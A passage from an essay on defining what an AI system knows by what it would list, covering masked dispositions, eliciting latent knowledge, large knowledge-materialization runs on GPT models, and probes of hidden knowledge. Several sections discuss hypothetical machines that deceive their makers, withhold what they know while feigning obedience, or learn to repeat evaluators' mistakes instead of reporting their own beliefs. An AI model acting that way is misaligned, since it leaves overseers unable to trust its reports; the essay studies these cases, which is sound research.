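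The revised definition can stay the same for all AGIs because B may differ from one machine to the next, just as different glasses may be fragile for different reasons. But applying it requires looking inside the machine to find B. Theorem 2 would also need a new proof, since simulating the machine as it is would no longer give the right list. And the revision does not help with ψ. At noon the machine already had the mathematical ability that, together with the command, would make it list ψ, so it really was disposed to list ψ before it knew that ψ was true.

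Lewis's account also has trouble with masked and mimicked dispositions. Busck Gundersen (2017) examined several ways to defend it against them and concluded that none works. A disposition is masked if it is still there but something blocks the response, as an antidote stops a poison from killing. A machine that permanently stores φ but filters it out of its output has a masked disposition to list φ. Holding the stored sentence fixed makes no difference, because the machine never lost it.

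A mimicked disposition is one that a thing appears to have because something else produces the response. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish ends up in pieces whenever anything strikes it, because a man who hates the sound comes and tears it apart. Lewis is unsure whether to call the dish fragile. Similarly, a machine may list a sentence it disbelieves because it expects the sentence to please the person who gave the command.

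One might deal with the filter by defining what a machine knows as what it would list if it received the command and were obedient, but this invites the conditional fallacy again. Southwood gives the example of a woman who is attacked in the street and is too frightened even to choose to scream. She would have screamed if she had chosen to, but it does not follow that she was able to scream, because she would have had to overcome her terror to make that choice. Making a disobedient machine obedient might likewise require large internal changes, and the changed machine might not know the same things as the original.

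### Truthfulness and honesty

A machine can be truthful without being honest, or the reverse, though people often use the words interchangeably. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if whoever gives it believes it. In one of their examples, a football referee judging whether a player is offside relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If he repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he wrongly thinks they took bribes. When he overrules them, he too is honest but not truthful.

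A machine can also be truthful without being honest. Suppose a machine believes that G, the sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, is false. To deceive its makers, it lists everything that follows from PA and G, and it adds K(φ) for every φ on the list, as the lucky machine did. If G is true, everything on the list is true and the machine satisfies all four laws. By Definition 1, it then knows G even though it believes G is false, whereas the lucky machine accepted the axiom that the coin toss gave it.

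E3 requires the list to be truthful, not honest. An obedient machine has to be honest and also list everything it knows. A machine that answers the command with an empty list has not listed anything it disbelieves, but it has still disobeyed.

### Training a machine to report what it believes

If engineers could train machines to be honest, they might be able to justify something close to the obedience assumption instead of taking it for granted. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. It is hardest when the machine knows things its developers can't check. An AI system may also have reasons of its own to hide what it knows or can do.

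Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that receives weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports contain measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, but not of sunshine. The developers see the same reports, so during training they can check an answer about temperature but have to rely on their best guess for an answer about sunshine.

The researchers represent such situations with causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from sunshine to temperature means sunshine affects temperature. Arrows into the AI's answer show what information the AI has when it answers, and arrows into the reward show what the reward depends on. There is no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers can't observe sunshine.

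One diagram represents the real world, and another represents the AI's beliefs about it. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's real value. It is honest if it gives a value that is at least as likely as any other, according to the AI's diagram and the information the AI has. The researchers call an AI robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward however the circumstances change. For example, such an AI would stop relying on the wind measurements if it learned that the instrument had jammed.

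Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, an AI that is capable enough and has enough information to work out the correct answer is honest if and only if it is truthful, because its best guesses are always right. Developers might therefore hope to produce an honest AI by rewarding true answers.

But training covers only some situations, and the AI may behave differently in others. Suppose the developers assume that warm, dry days are sunny, and this happens to be right for every report they use in training. The AI then starts work in a country where many warm, dry days are overcast, and it can tell from the wind which ones are. The problem arises as follows:

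1. One possible AI answers with its own best guess about sunshine. Another answers with what the developers would guess.
2. On every report used in training, the two give the same answer. Both answers are right, so both AIs receive the full reward.
3. If the training method selects an AI only by the reward it earns, it may produce either one.
4. In the new country, the second AI reports sunshine on days when it believes the sky is overcast.

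Friedl and colleagues call an AI of the second kind an evaluation simulator. They prove that if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI, even when the feedback during training is perfect. They conclude that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent.

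If the evaluator already makes mistakes during training, and the AI can learn to predict them, then in suitable environments every robustly capable AI is dishonest. This is because it earns the most reward by repeating the evaluator's mistakes. Random mistakes need not have this effect, since the AI can't predict them.

The proof's central assumption is that the training method does not favour any AI over another that performs equally well in training. Real training methods may not satisfy this. They might favour simpler systems, for example, and an honest AI might be simpler than one that also has to predict what its evaluators think. The researchers also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of those variables, and that the AI is not mistaken about what it observes.

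The theorem shows only that behaviour during training can't guarantee honesty under these conditions. It does not rule out honest AIs, or show that dishonest ones are likely. Developers could avoid the conditions by finding an evaluator that never makes mistakes, or by using information about what happens inside the AI. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing feedback with interpretability methods, which try to identify what a system's internal states represent.

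They set aside differences in mathematical ability, so their theorem is not directly about arithmetic, but the same reasoning applies to training a machine to obey Alexander's command. Suppose engineers reward a machine for listing the sentences it seems to know, and use PA to check its answers. One machine learns to list what it knows, while another learns to list what the engineers would accept. As long as the training examples involve only theorems of PA, the engineers can't tell the machines apart. Later, both machines become convinced that PA is consistent and count this as knowledge. The first lists it, but the second does not, because PA can't prove it. By Definition 1, only the first machine knows that PA is consistent.

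These two machines eventually give different lists, but an obedient machine and a disobedient one can give the same list forever. The Prover, which counts only theorems of PA as knowledge, obeys the command by listing all of them. Suppose the Bettor, which also counts anything it considers at least 99% likely, withholds whatever it has not proved from PA. It would then be disobeying the command while listing the same sentences as the Prover. Reading both endless lists in full would not reveal which machine was obedient. Further questions might, though not if the Bettor kept up the pretence as consistently as a super-super-spartan.

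Alexander can reply that an idealised theory may stipulate obedience without a way to detect it, just as an economist may study perfectly honest traders without being able to recognise one. This is a good defence of Theorem 1, as long as Alexander also stipulates that the command does not change what the machine knows. But a researcher who wants to apply the theorem to a real AGI needs some reason to think that the machine meets these conditions. Neither its list nor its training record can establish this, so the researcher would have to look for evidence inside the machine, which Definition 1 was meant to make unnecessary.

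## GPT-4.1 and other models asked to list what they know

Even a model that complies with the request may be unable to produce one complete list of what it knows. Since 2024, a group centred on TU Dresden has been sending language models large numbers of prompts, each asking for everything the model knows about one person, place or thing, and storing the answers in a database. The group calls this knowledge materialization. Nobody seems to have come closer to carrying out Alexander's command, though the group was not testing his definition.

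In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to "return all facts that you know for the subject". They asked for a list because ordinary tests use fixed questions, which can reveal only the knowledge that somebody thought to ask about.

These prompts differ greatly from Alexander's thought experiment. He asks about arithmetic, while the prompts are about everyday facts and instruct the model to return an empty list if the subject is not a named thing. None of the 1,000 entries sampled from a later list were about mathematics. The lists also contain nothing like K, so they can't show whether a model knows that it knows something. Names in the lists can be ambiguous, since "Munich" may be a city or a 2005 film, while a sentence of EA is an exact string of symbols with a fixed meaning.

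Alexander's machine receives one command and then works alone forever. A language model answers millions of short prompts, usually without seeing its earlier answers, while a separate program chooses the next question and joins the answers. The model's answers are also limited in length, sometimes wrong, and may differ when the same prompt is repeated.

### How the list grows

The procedure works like this:

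1. The researchers choose a starting subject. Hu and colleagues chose Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who wrote about linked documents in 1945.
2. The model states what it knows about him as triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object. One triple might be (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT).
3. The model sorts the objects into named things, such as MIT, and everything else, such as dates.
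4. Each new name becomes the subject of another prompt. This took the program to MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.
5. The program continues, one layer of names after another, until no new names appear or the researchers stop it.
6. The researchers merge duplicates, such as the relations "isA" and "instanceOf", or the entries for John F. Kennedy and John Fitzgerald Kennedy.

The prompt influences how much the model lists. In early trials, the model gave similar numbers of facts for famous and obscure subjects, so the researchers added to the prompt that a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and a less popular one only 5 or 10. In the finished list, 860,000 subjects had 10 triples, 66,000 had 50, and most of the others had close to 10 or 50. The model's knowledge probably doesn't come in such round amounts. If it stopped at ten because the prompt mentioned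 ten, then under Definition 1, applied to this prompt, the eleventh fact would count as unknown.

Merging causes a different problem, because it can add statements that the model never made. The GPT-4.1 list gives "tt0078588" as the "method" of the television series *Connections*. This is the series' identifier in a film database. The error probably arose when the program merged two relations, so the model may never have made this statement. Definition 1 counts only what the machine itself would list, so one would have to apply it to the unmerged output, including duplicates.

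### Three large lists

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models available in summer 2025. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used the newer GPT-5.1. In that run, the program gave each thing an identifier and a short description as it went along, to distinguish the two Munichs. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, did the sorting and matching.

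| Model | Triples | Things named or described | Time | Cost | Triples judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 27 hours | $3,500 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 18 days | $14,136 | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 70 days | $6,992 | 94.5% |

The researchers measured accuracy in different ways, so the increase in the last column is not a reliable measure of progress. For GPT-4o-mini, another language model compared 1,000 triples with excerpts from web searches. It found that the excerpts directly supported 31% and made another 61% plausible, while 7% were false. For GPT-4.1, a similar automatic check of 1,000 triples and a manual check of 100 both found about 75% true. The manual check found 14% false and the automatic check found 19.5% false.

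The GPT-5.1 figure comes from a person who checked 200 triples using a description of each subject written by GPT-5.1. The descriptions make it easier to work out what a triple means, but they could also bias the judge. Three AI judges working without the descriptions rated between 76% and 84% of triples true. The improvement over GPT-4.1 may therefore be much smaller than it appears in the table.

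None of the three lists is complete. The researchers stopped the first two runs at the tenth layer, and the third included questions about only some 1 million of the 1.6 million things found. A statement missing from any of these lists might have appeared if the run had continued.

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, collected 50 triples from the GPT-4.1 list that they could not verify and looked for the cause. In 32 of them, the object was wrong, though often related to the right one. For example, the list names William McKinley, the US president who died in 1901, as the current representative of a congressional district in Ohio. Nine others had an ambiguous, obscure or non-existent subject, and the last nine had doubtful relations like the one for *Connections*.

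The list therefore fails E3, the law that everything on it is true. Definition 1 still implies that GPT-4.1 knows that McKinley is in Congress. Hu and colleagues in Dresden are more cautious in their paper on GPT-4o-mini, where they write that they would be equally happy to call their database a "belief base". Because it contains false and inconsistent statements, they consider it knowledge only in the most minimal of the senses that Fierro and colleagues distinguish.

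Ghosh and colleagues contrast the 75% with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and conclude that the model's factual accuracy is lower than such tests suggest. The comparison is loose, because MMLU covers academic subjects and includes the right answer among the options, while the list is full of minor films, companies and villages. Still, a model that does well on questions other people have chosen can clearly do worse when it chooses what to state.

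### Marriages that go one way

If Ann is married to Bob, then Bob is married to Ann, but the GPT-4.1 list often has only one of two such statements. Ghosh and colleagues found both directions for 16% of its spouse statements and 23% of its sibling statements. The GPT-4o-mini list had both directions for only 8,000 of its 318,000 spouse statements, or about 2.5%.

To test whether the program had failed to collect the other half, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 spouse statements whose reverse was missing and asked GPT-4.1 for the reverse. The model gave the missing statement in 9% of cases, gave an empty answer in 13%, and made something up in the rest. Incomplete collection therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

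Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric, but I don't think the test shows this. A model could accept that marriage is mutual and still fail to recall Bob's wife when asked about Bob. Other researchers have found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Some of the original statements may also have been false. For instance, the GPT-4o-mini list gives the cartoonist Jorge Cham an invented wife, so that statement has no correct reverse.

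Under Definition 1, a machine can know that Ann is married to Bob without knowing that Bob is married to Ann. If it also listed the rule that marriage is mutual, but still not the second fact, it would violate E2, which requires a machine to list whatever follows from its entries by modus ponens. Alexander's idealised machine could eventually list the missing fact because it has unlimited time, but the program that questions GPT-4.1 allows it only one short answer per subject.

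The 9% raise another problem for the definition. GPT-4.1 left these statements out when it could have listed them, but supplied them in response to a narrower request. Whether it knows them under the definition depends on which request counts as the command.

### A million people and nobody

Ghosh and colleagues also asked ChatGPT how many individual persons it knew. It replied, "I don't 'know' any individual persons". In its list, GPT-4.1 classes 1,200,692 entries as a person or a human.

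The two are not necessarily in conflict. Knowing a person usually means having met them, and in that sense ChatGPT was right. The list also exaggerates the number, since some people appear under more than one name and others may not exist. (Ghosh and colleagues estimate that alternative names inflate the list's total number of entries by at least 2%.)

When asked whether it knew more males or more females, ChatGPT answered that it would "know" more males. Ghosh and colleagues mark this as false because the list has 1.16 female gender statements for every male one. However, only about 22% of the people on the list have a stated gender, and the model may state gender more often for women. The GPT-4o-mini list has almost twice as many female as male gender statements, yet it has more male than female first names. So ChatGPT's answer could be right even if what it knows is defined by the list.

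The exchange shows a practical problem with Alexander's command. If a model replied to "Enumerate all the EA-sentences which you know" that it doesn't really "know" anything, and so listed nothing, it would know nothing by Definition 1. The Dresden prompts seem to avoid this by asking about one subject at a time and telling the model it is an expert in building knowledge bases. But then the list contains what the model writes in that role, which may differ from what it would say in conversation.

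### Runs that end and runs that don't

The three large runs could not show whether a model ever runs out of things to list, so Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tried narrower topics. They ran the procedure with GPT-4.1-mini ten times each on ancient Babylon, the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, an index of German shares. All 30 runs ended. A run on Babylon took about three hours and produced 1,670 names and 11,671 triples on average.

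Other models, each run twice on Babylon, behaved very differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 3.3 finished in about an hour. Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken, a small European model, were still running when the researchers stopped them after 96 hours. By then, Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples, many of them invented or off topic. It had even added the Central Bank of Iraq, which dates from 1947. Teuken kept adding syllables to a king's name, producing strings like "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu", and each extra syllable counted as a new name.

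The language of the prompt also affected whether GPT-4.1-mini finished its list. It finished in English and six other languages, but not in Italian, German or French. In Italian, for example, it went from "government of Elam" to "government of Elam during the Babylonian period", and kept generating similar variations.

Definition 1 allows endless lists, but it can't distinguish a machine that continues because it has more to list from one that is stuck repeating a syllable. Under this definition, whatever Teuken wrote about each version of the king would count as something it knows.

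Even the unfinished runs would probably end eventually. A model's answers have a maximum length, so it can produce only finitely many different names, and the program does not need to ask about the same name twice. But there are so many possible names that this limit makes no practical difference. Someone watching after 96 hours is in much the same position as someone watching an endless list, and Giordano and Razniewski say they can't rule out that the Italian, German and French runs would have finished later.

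When a run ends, anyone can check whether a sentence is missing from its list, which they can't do with an endless list. The answer applies only to that run, though, and a different setup can change whether the run ends at all. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, November 2026) describes a tool for running the procedure on any topic and reports another test of gpt-oss-120b on Babylon, with a different model sorting the names. The run had produced 53,136 triples when it reached the six-hour limit, whereas in 2025 the model had finished with an average of 5,689. Llama 3.3 completed the topic in both German and Italian within 40 minutes.

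Runs on larger topics can also finish. Gemma 4, a recent open-weight model from Google, listed what it knew about Germany, starting from Berlin, and finished after 6.3 days with 223,237 triples. Nobody has yet seen a run on all topics finish. Giordano and Razniewski point out that such a run could go on indefinitely if the model keeps inventing things about a single subtopic. They suggest that researchers who stop a general run early can expect it to have finished the subtopics it reached at least 20 layers before the stopping point. By that rule, the GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 runs, which stopped at layer 10, can't be expected to have finished any subtopics.

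### Ten different lists of Babylon

The repeated runs most directly test whether a real model has one definite list, as Alexander's definition presupposes. Giordano and Razniewski set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, to zero. The model should then always pick the most likely next word and give the same answer every time, but small differences in how computers round numbers can change which word ranks as most likely, and everything after it may then change too.

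The ten Babylon lists had similar lengths but different contents. On average, two lists shared only about a third of their combined distinct names. Some mismatches were trivial, such as "God Marduk" on one list and "Marduk" on the other. If names with nearly the same meaning are counted as matches, about 58% of the names on one list have a match on the other.

The statements varied even more. For Hammurabi, the starting subject, the model gave between 14 and 40 triples per run, and two of the runs shared only three. Two runs gave the same seven triples about the Celestial Bull, a mythical animal, and the other eight gave none. The ten runs produced 53,320 different triples about Babylon, of which only 1,160 appeared in every run.

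The model's knowledge did not necessarily change between runs. Giordano and Razniewski looked at 20 names that appeared in the first run but not in the second. Ten were missing because the second run never reached the subject that had led to them in the first, five appeared in a slightly different form, and five were missing because the model left out a connecting statement or sorted a phrase differently. An early omission can therefore remove a whole branch of the list, including statements that the model would have made if prompted.

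Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely changed the overlap in names, from 33% to 32%. Runs started from ten different subjects, some famous and some obscure, also overlapped by 33%. The language of the prompt mattered much more. The Turkish run ended with 412 names, while the Italian run had reached 11,759 when the researchers stopped it. So the list depends on the language of the command, as it did for the man who had memorised the rules of the Chinese room.

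Definition 1 does not determine what a model knows if its list changes from run to run, and Alexander excludes machines that make random choices. To include them, one would have to decide how often a sentence must appear:

| A triple about Babylon counts as known if it appears in | Number of known triples |
|---|---|
| at least one of the ten runs | 53,320 |
| at least three | 12,738 |
| all ten | 1,160 |

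Giordano and Razniewski required three appearances for an entry to be included in the released version of the Babylon list. They chose three because the number of entries falls steeply as the threshold rises to that point and more slowly afterwards, and because the resulting list is about as long as a typical run. These are good reasons for a database, but they don't show that three appearances are the right threshold for knowledge.

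A definition based on probability would keep part of Alexander's theory. Suppose a machine's only randomness comes from tossing a fair coin, and say it knows φ if it would list φ with probability greater than one half. The set of known sentences is still computably enumerable, so a version of Theorem 2 still holds. A program can simulate the machine for longer and longer series of tosses, add up the probabilities of the series that lead to φ, and print φ once the total passes one half.

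E2 may not hold, even if the machine reasons perfectly within each run. Suppose there are ten equally likely runs, with φ appearing in runs 1 to 6 and φ → ψ in runs 5 to 10. Only runs 5 and 6 contain both, so ψ may appear only in those two. The machine then knows φ and φ → ψ but not ψ, so the theorem about code and truthfulness would not apply to it, just as it did not to the Bettor.

One can measure roughly how much a model states, and how accurately, even if its exact list is different every time. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models to state everything they knew about subjects from a set of 10,000. They measured how many of a model's statements agreed with Wikipedia and other websites, and how much of the information in those sources the model covered. These scores barely changed over five runs. Such scores may be enough for comparing models, but applying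 Definition 1 requires determining whether a machine knows one particular sentence.

### Why the researchers call it a lower bound

In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano and colleagues call a list obtained this way a "lower bound" on what a model holds, because the wording of the prompt can affect what the model states. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, applied the same idea to prose by having GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. They warn that "an omitted fact is not evidence the model lacks it".

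Definition 1 implies that a machine doesn't know any sentence it would omit. Alexander could reply that these models had no chance to give a full list. They had to keep their answers short, the program stopped early, and the prompt told them not to be "too wordy". An obedient machine with unlimited time would leave nothing out. This reply is fair, but it means that no list from a current model can show that the model doesn't know something, even under his definition. When asked, for example, GPT-4.1 supplied 9% of the spouse statements that its list had left out.

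A list may omit some of the model's beliefs, as the phrase "lower bound" implies, but it may also include entries that aren't beliefs at all. Giordano and colleagues deliberately include false beliefs as well as true ones, so a false entry can still count. But if a model invents a wife for somebody in one run and leaves her out of the next, it's doubtful that the model believed she existed.

Researchers often can't tell which entries to remove. In a random sample of claims from the GPT-5-mini encyclopedia, Saeed and Razniewski found support for 68.4% and evidence against only 1.2%. They could not verify the other 30.5%, which might be obscure facts or convincing inventions. Sources supported 94% of claims about subjects close to the starting point, but only 56% of claims about subjects five steps further out. The share of refuted claims stayed at 2% or less, so the share they could not verify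 grew.

Newer models also differ greatly in how much they write. When Giordano and colleagues questioned eight models about Babylon, Llama 3.3 gave about 10 triples per subject and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash about 106. Gemma 4 stated 63,900 facts about San Francisco in Spanish but only 51,200 in English. A model that gives a longer list might know more, have a lower standard for what to include, or just write more, and counting entries does not distinguish these explanations.

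The group set out its wider aims in *Epistemic Twins* (2026), by Simon Razniewski and colleagues. Researchers usually study a model by testing it on set tasks or by tracing its outputs to the numbers inside it. The paper argues that both methods require the experimenter to know what to look for, and proposes building large, readable approximations of a model's "knowledge (or beliefs)", which people could search for things nobody thought to ask about.

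If a list only approximates what a model knows, the researchers can call it incomplete when a second run with a better prompt brings out a fact that the first run missed. Definition 1 rules this out because it equates the model's knowledge with the list produced by the command. Saying that GPT-4.1 knew the missing spouses all along therefore requires a notion of knowledge that doesn't depend on one list.

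## Language models that rank answers better than they state them

GPT-4.1 left facts out of its list that it supplied when asked a narrower question. A model might also hold answers that it almost never gives, however often it is asked. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looks for such answers, so it needs a definition of knowledge that does not depend on what a model writes. Under its definition, a model knows the answer to a question to the extent that it scores right answers higher than wrong ones.

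### One question and six answers

Let q be a question, and let Ω be the set of all pairs (a, b) in which a is a correct answer and b is a plausible but incorrect one. Let S(q, a) be a score for the answer a, computed from the model. The degree to which the model knows the answer is

R(q) = (1/|Ω|) · Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, b)],

where the sum runs over all the pairs in Ω, |Ω| is the number of pairs, and 1[…] is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. R is therefore the share of pairs that the score puts in the right order. (Gekhman and colleagues call it K, but that letter already stands for knowledge in EA.) If R = 1, they say that the model knows the answer perfectly.

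An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. One is the probability that the model would generate the answer. Another, called P(True), is the probability that the model would label the answer correct if asked. An internal score can also use the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The internal score in this study comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to tell from the hidden states whether an answer is correct. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks answers clearly better than every external score.

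In one example, the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
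| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **R** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. In the third column, "Volvo" has a higher probability than every wrong answer except "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" has the lowest probability of all, so R is 3/8. P(True) gets 5/8 because it ranks "Volvo" below both "BMW Group" and "BMW", and ranks "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer except "BMW Group", with which it ties. Ties don't count. The classifier ranks every pair correctly, so by its score Gemma knows the answer perfectly.

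However, the classifier gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, so a list of every answer it rated more likely right than wrong would be empty. Alexander's machine has to decide whether to write down each sentence, and a perfect ranking does not determine where the list should end.

### A thousand attempts at each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open-weight models from 2024: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and the authors of books. For each question, they did the following:

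1. They had the model answer once by always choosing the most likely next word, and then 1,000 more times with some randomness.
2. They added the reference answer if the model hadn't produced it, which was the case for 64% of the questions.
3. They had another language model judge which answers were correct.
4. They scored all the answers in each way and calculated R.

They trained the classifier on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. For each one, they gave the classifier the right answer and a wrong answer from the same model. They worried that a classifier trained on a mixture of questions might learn to recognise which questions the model could answer, instead of which answers were right.

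The classifier ranked answers better than any external score for every model and type of question. On average, its R was 40% higher than that of the best external score (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so all three models were better at recognising right answers than at generating them.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all the questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. Gekhman and colleagues' stricter count included only cases where the model had never given the right answer in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 1%. These made up 7.2% of the questions.

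### What the listing definition makes of the missing answers

If 1,000 attempts are a fair substitute for a list, Definition 1 counts these answers as unknown. Alexander sets no deadline, so he could reply that the right answer would turn up eventually. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the right answer would turn up, but so would every wrong one. One could instead count an answer as known if the model gives it with a probability above one half, as in the version of the definition for machines that toss coins. But that would count Gemma's wrong answer that BMW produces the Volvo B58 as knowledge.

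His better reply is that a machine with unlimited time can list any right answer it can recognise, by checking every candidate. Real models have a gap between recognising and stating, partly because they consider so few candidates. When Gekhman and colleagues used the classifier to choose among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they also put the reference answer among the candidates, it rose to 32.0%. For many questions, the classifier could have picked out the right answer if the model had suggested it.

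The machine has to do the checking itself, though, and the classifier was a separate program that the researchers had built. When Gemma checked its own answers through P(True), it rated "BMW Group" as highly as "Volvo Buses". If a model can use the information that the classifier finds, an idealised version of the model could use it to list the answer, and Definition 1 would count the answer as known. If the model can't use the information, it is doubtful that the model knows the answer. Neither case is a counterexample to the definition for idealised machines. But the reply relies on an idealised version of Gemma that nobody can build or question, so it doesn't help anyone find out what the real Gemma knows.

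### What a classifier finds inside a model

Whether the model can use the information is one of four things to check before attributing beliefs to it, according to Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They propose these requirements for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to some degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
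- **Coherence:** it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when producing its output.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in its hidden states by changing those states. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. Researchers find the state that seems to represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and push it towards "false". If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that state. *Inside-Out* defines hidden knowledge without requiring such a test. In the 9% of questions where the right answer never appeared, whatever the classifier detected was clearly not enough to make the model give that answer. The model might still use it for other tasks, just as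 a machine that lists no theorems might use them to design a bridge.

Herrmann and Levinstein also explain why accuracy alone is not enough. In earlier work, they examined a classifier that correctly classified more than 80% of simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added statements with "not", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. On a limited set of examples, truth may coincide with another property, such as being easy to verify online, and a classifier may learn that property instead.

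Herrmann and Levinstein disagree with Alexander about where to look for beliefs. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not be motivated by them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore think its behaviour is poor evidence of its beliefs, whereas researchers can read and change its internal states exactly. Alexander avoided internal states because the next machine might work differently. The same problem can arise within one machine if it represents truth in different ways for different subjects.

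Evidence is mixed on whether classifiers trained on a model's hidden states can detect true answers across different tasks. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that hidden states carry information about whether an answer is true, but that classifiers generalise only between tasks requiring similar skills. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on different tasks have little in common and transfer badly. However, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that classifiers trained only on simple statements also worked on logical variations of them and on short question answering. These results may be compatible, since the failures were worst between very different tasks. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found, with all three methods it tested, that true and false statements became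 harder to separate as their wording moved away from the model's training data. A definition of knowledge based on a classifier could therefore depend on wording, as one based on a list does.

A classifier may also detect something not specific to the model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained classifiers to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, classifiers that read the model's own hidden states did no better than classifiers that read another model's. The researchers suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier instead ranked answers to a single question, but the same check would be useful there. If a classifier that read Llama's hidden states ranked Gemma's answers just as well, the ranking would be weaker evidence of what Gemma in particular knows.

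Some errors may be undetectable from a model's hidden states. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, conclude that these states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. When a model recalls the wrong knowledge, its hidden states look much as they do when it answers correctly.

### A small model that always answers yes

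In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) distinguish between what a model writes, what its output probabilities show and what its hidden states contain. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. If we judged its knowledge by these answers, we would have to say it knew that all 1,200 conclusions followed, including the 600 that didn't.

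A classifier trained on other logical structures did much better, scoring a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one about 96% of the time. But the model's output probabilities did nearly as well, at 89%. The model always gave "yes" the higher probability, but by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. It therefore ranked the conclusions fairly well but applied the wrong cut-off. Moving the cut-off raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, and adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the classifier's advantage over the probabilities fell from 0.076 to 0.008, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking.

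Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers have called hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. This doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because R depends only on the order of the scores and has no cut-off to correct. P(True) is also an output probability, and the classifier still beat it. Villuri and colleagues also tested artificial reasoning problems, whereas *Inside-Out* tested facts about the world. But their result matters for Definition 1, which depends only on what a machine writes, because a poorly placed cut-off inside the machine could keep thousands of sentences off its list or add thousands of false ones.

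They also found that classifiers can seem to detect what a model knows when they are responding to surface features of its answers. When models wrote out conclusions in their own words, ten visible features of the text, including its length and format, predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did, or better. Something similar could have helped the classifier in *Inside-Out*. The model produced the classifier's right examples by always choosing the most likely next word, and its wrong examples by sampling with a lot of randomness, so the classifier may have learned partly to tell these two sources apart. Even if it did, that can't fully explain its rankings, because it put "Volvo Buses" first although Gemma was far more likely to answer "BMW".

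### Prompts that bring out the missing answers

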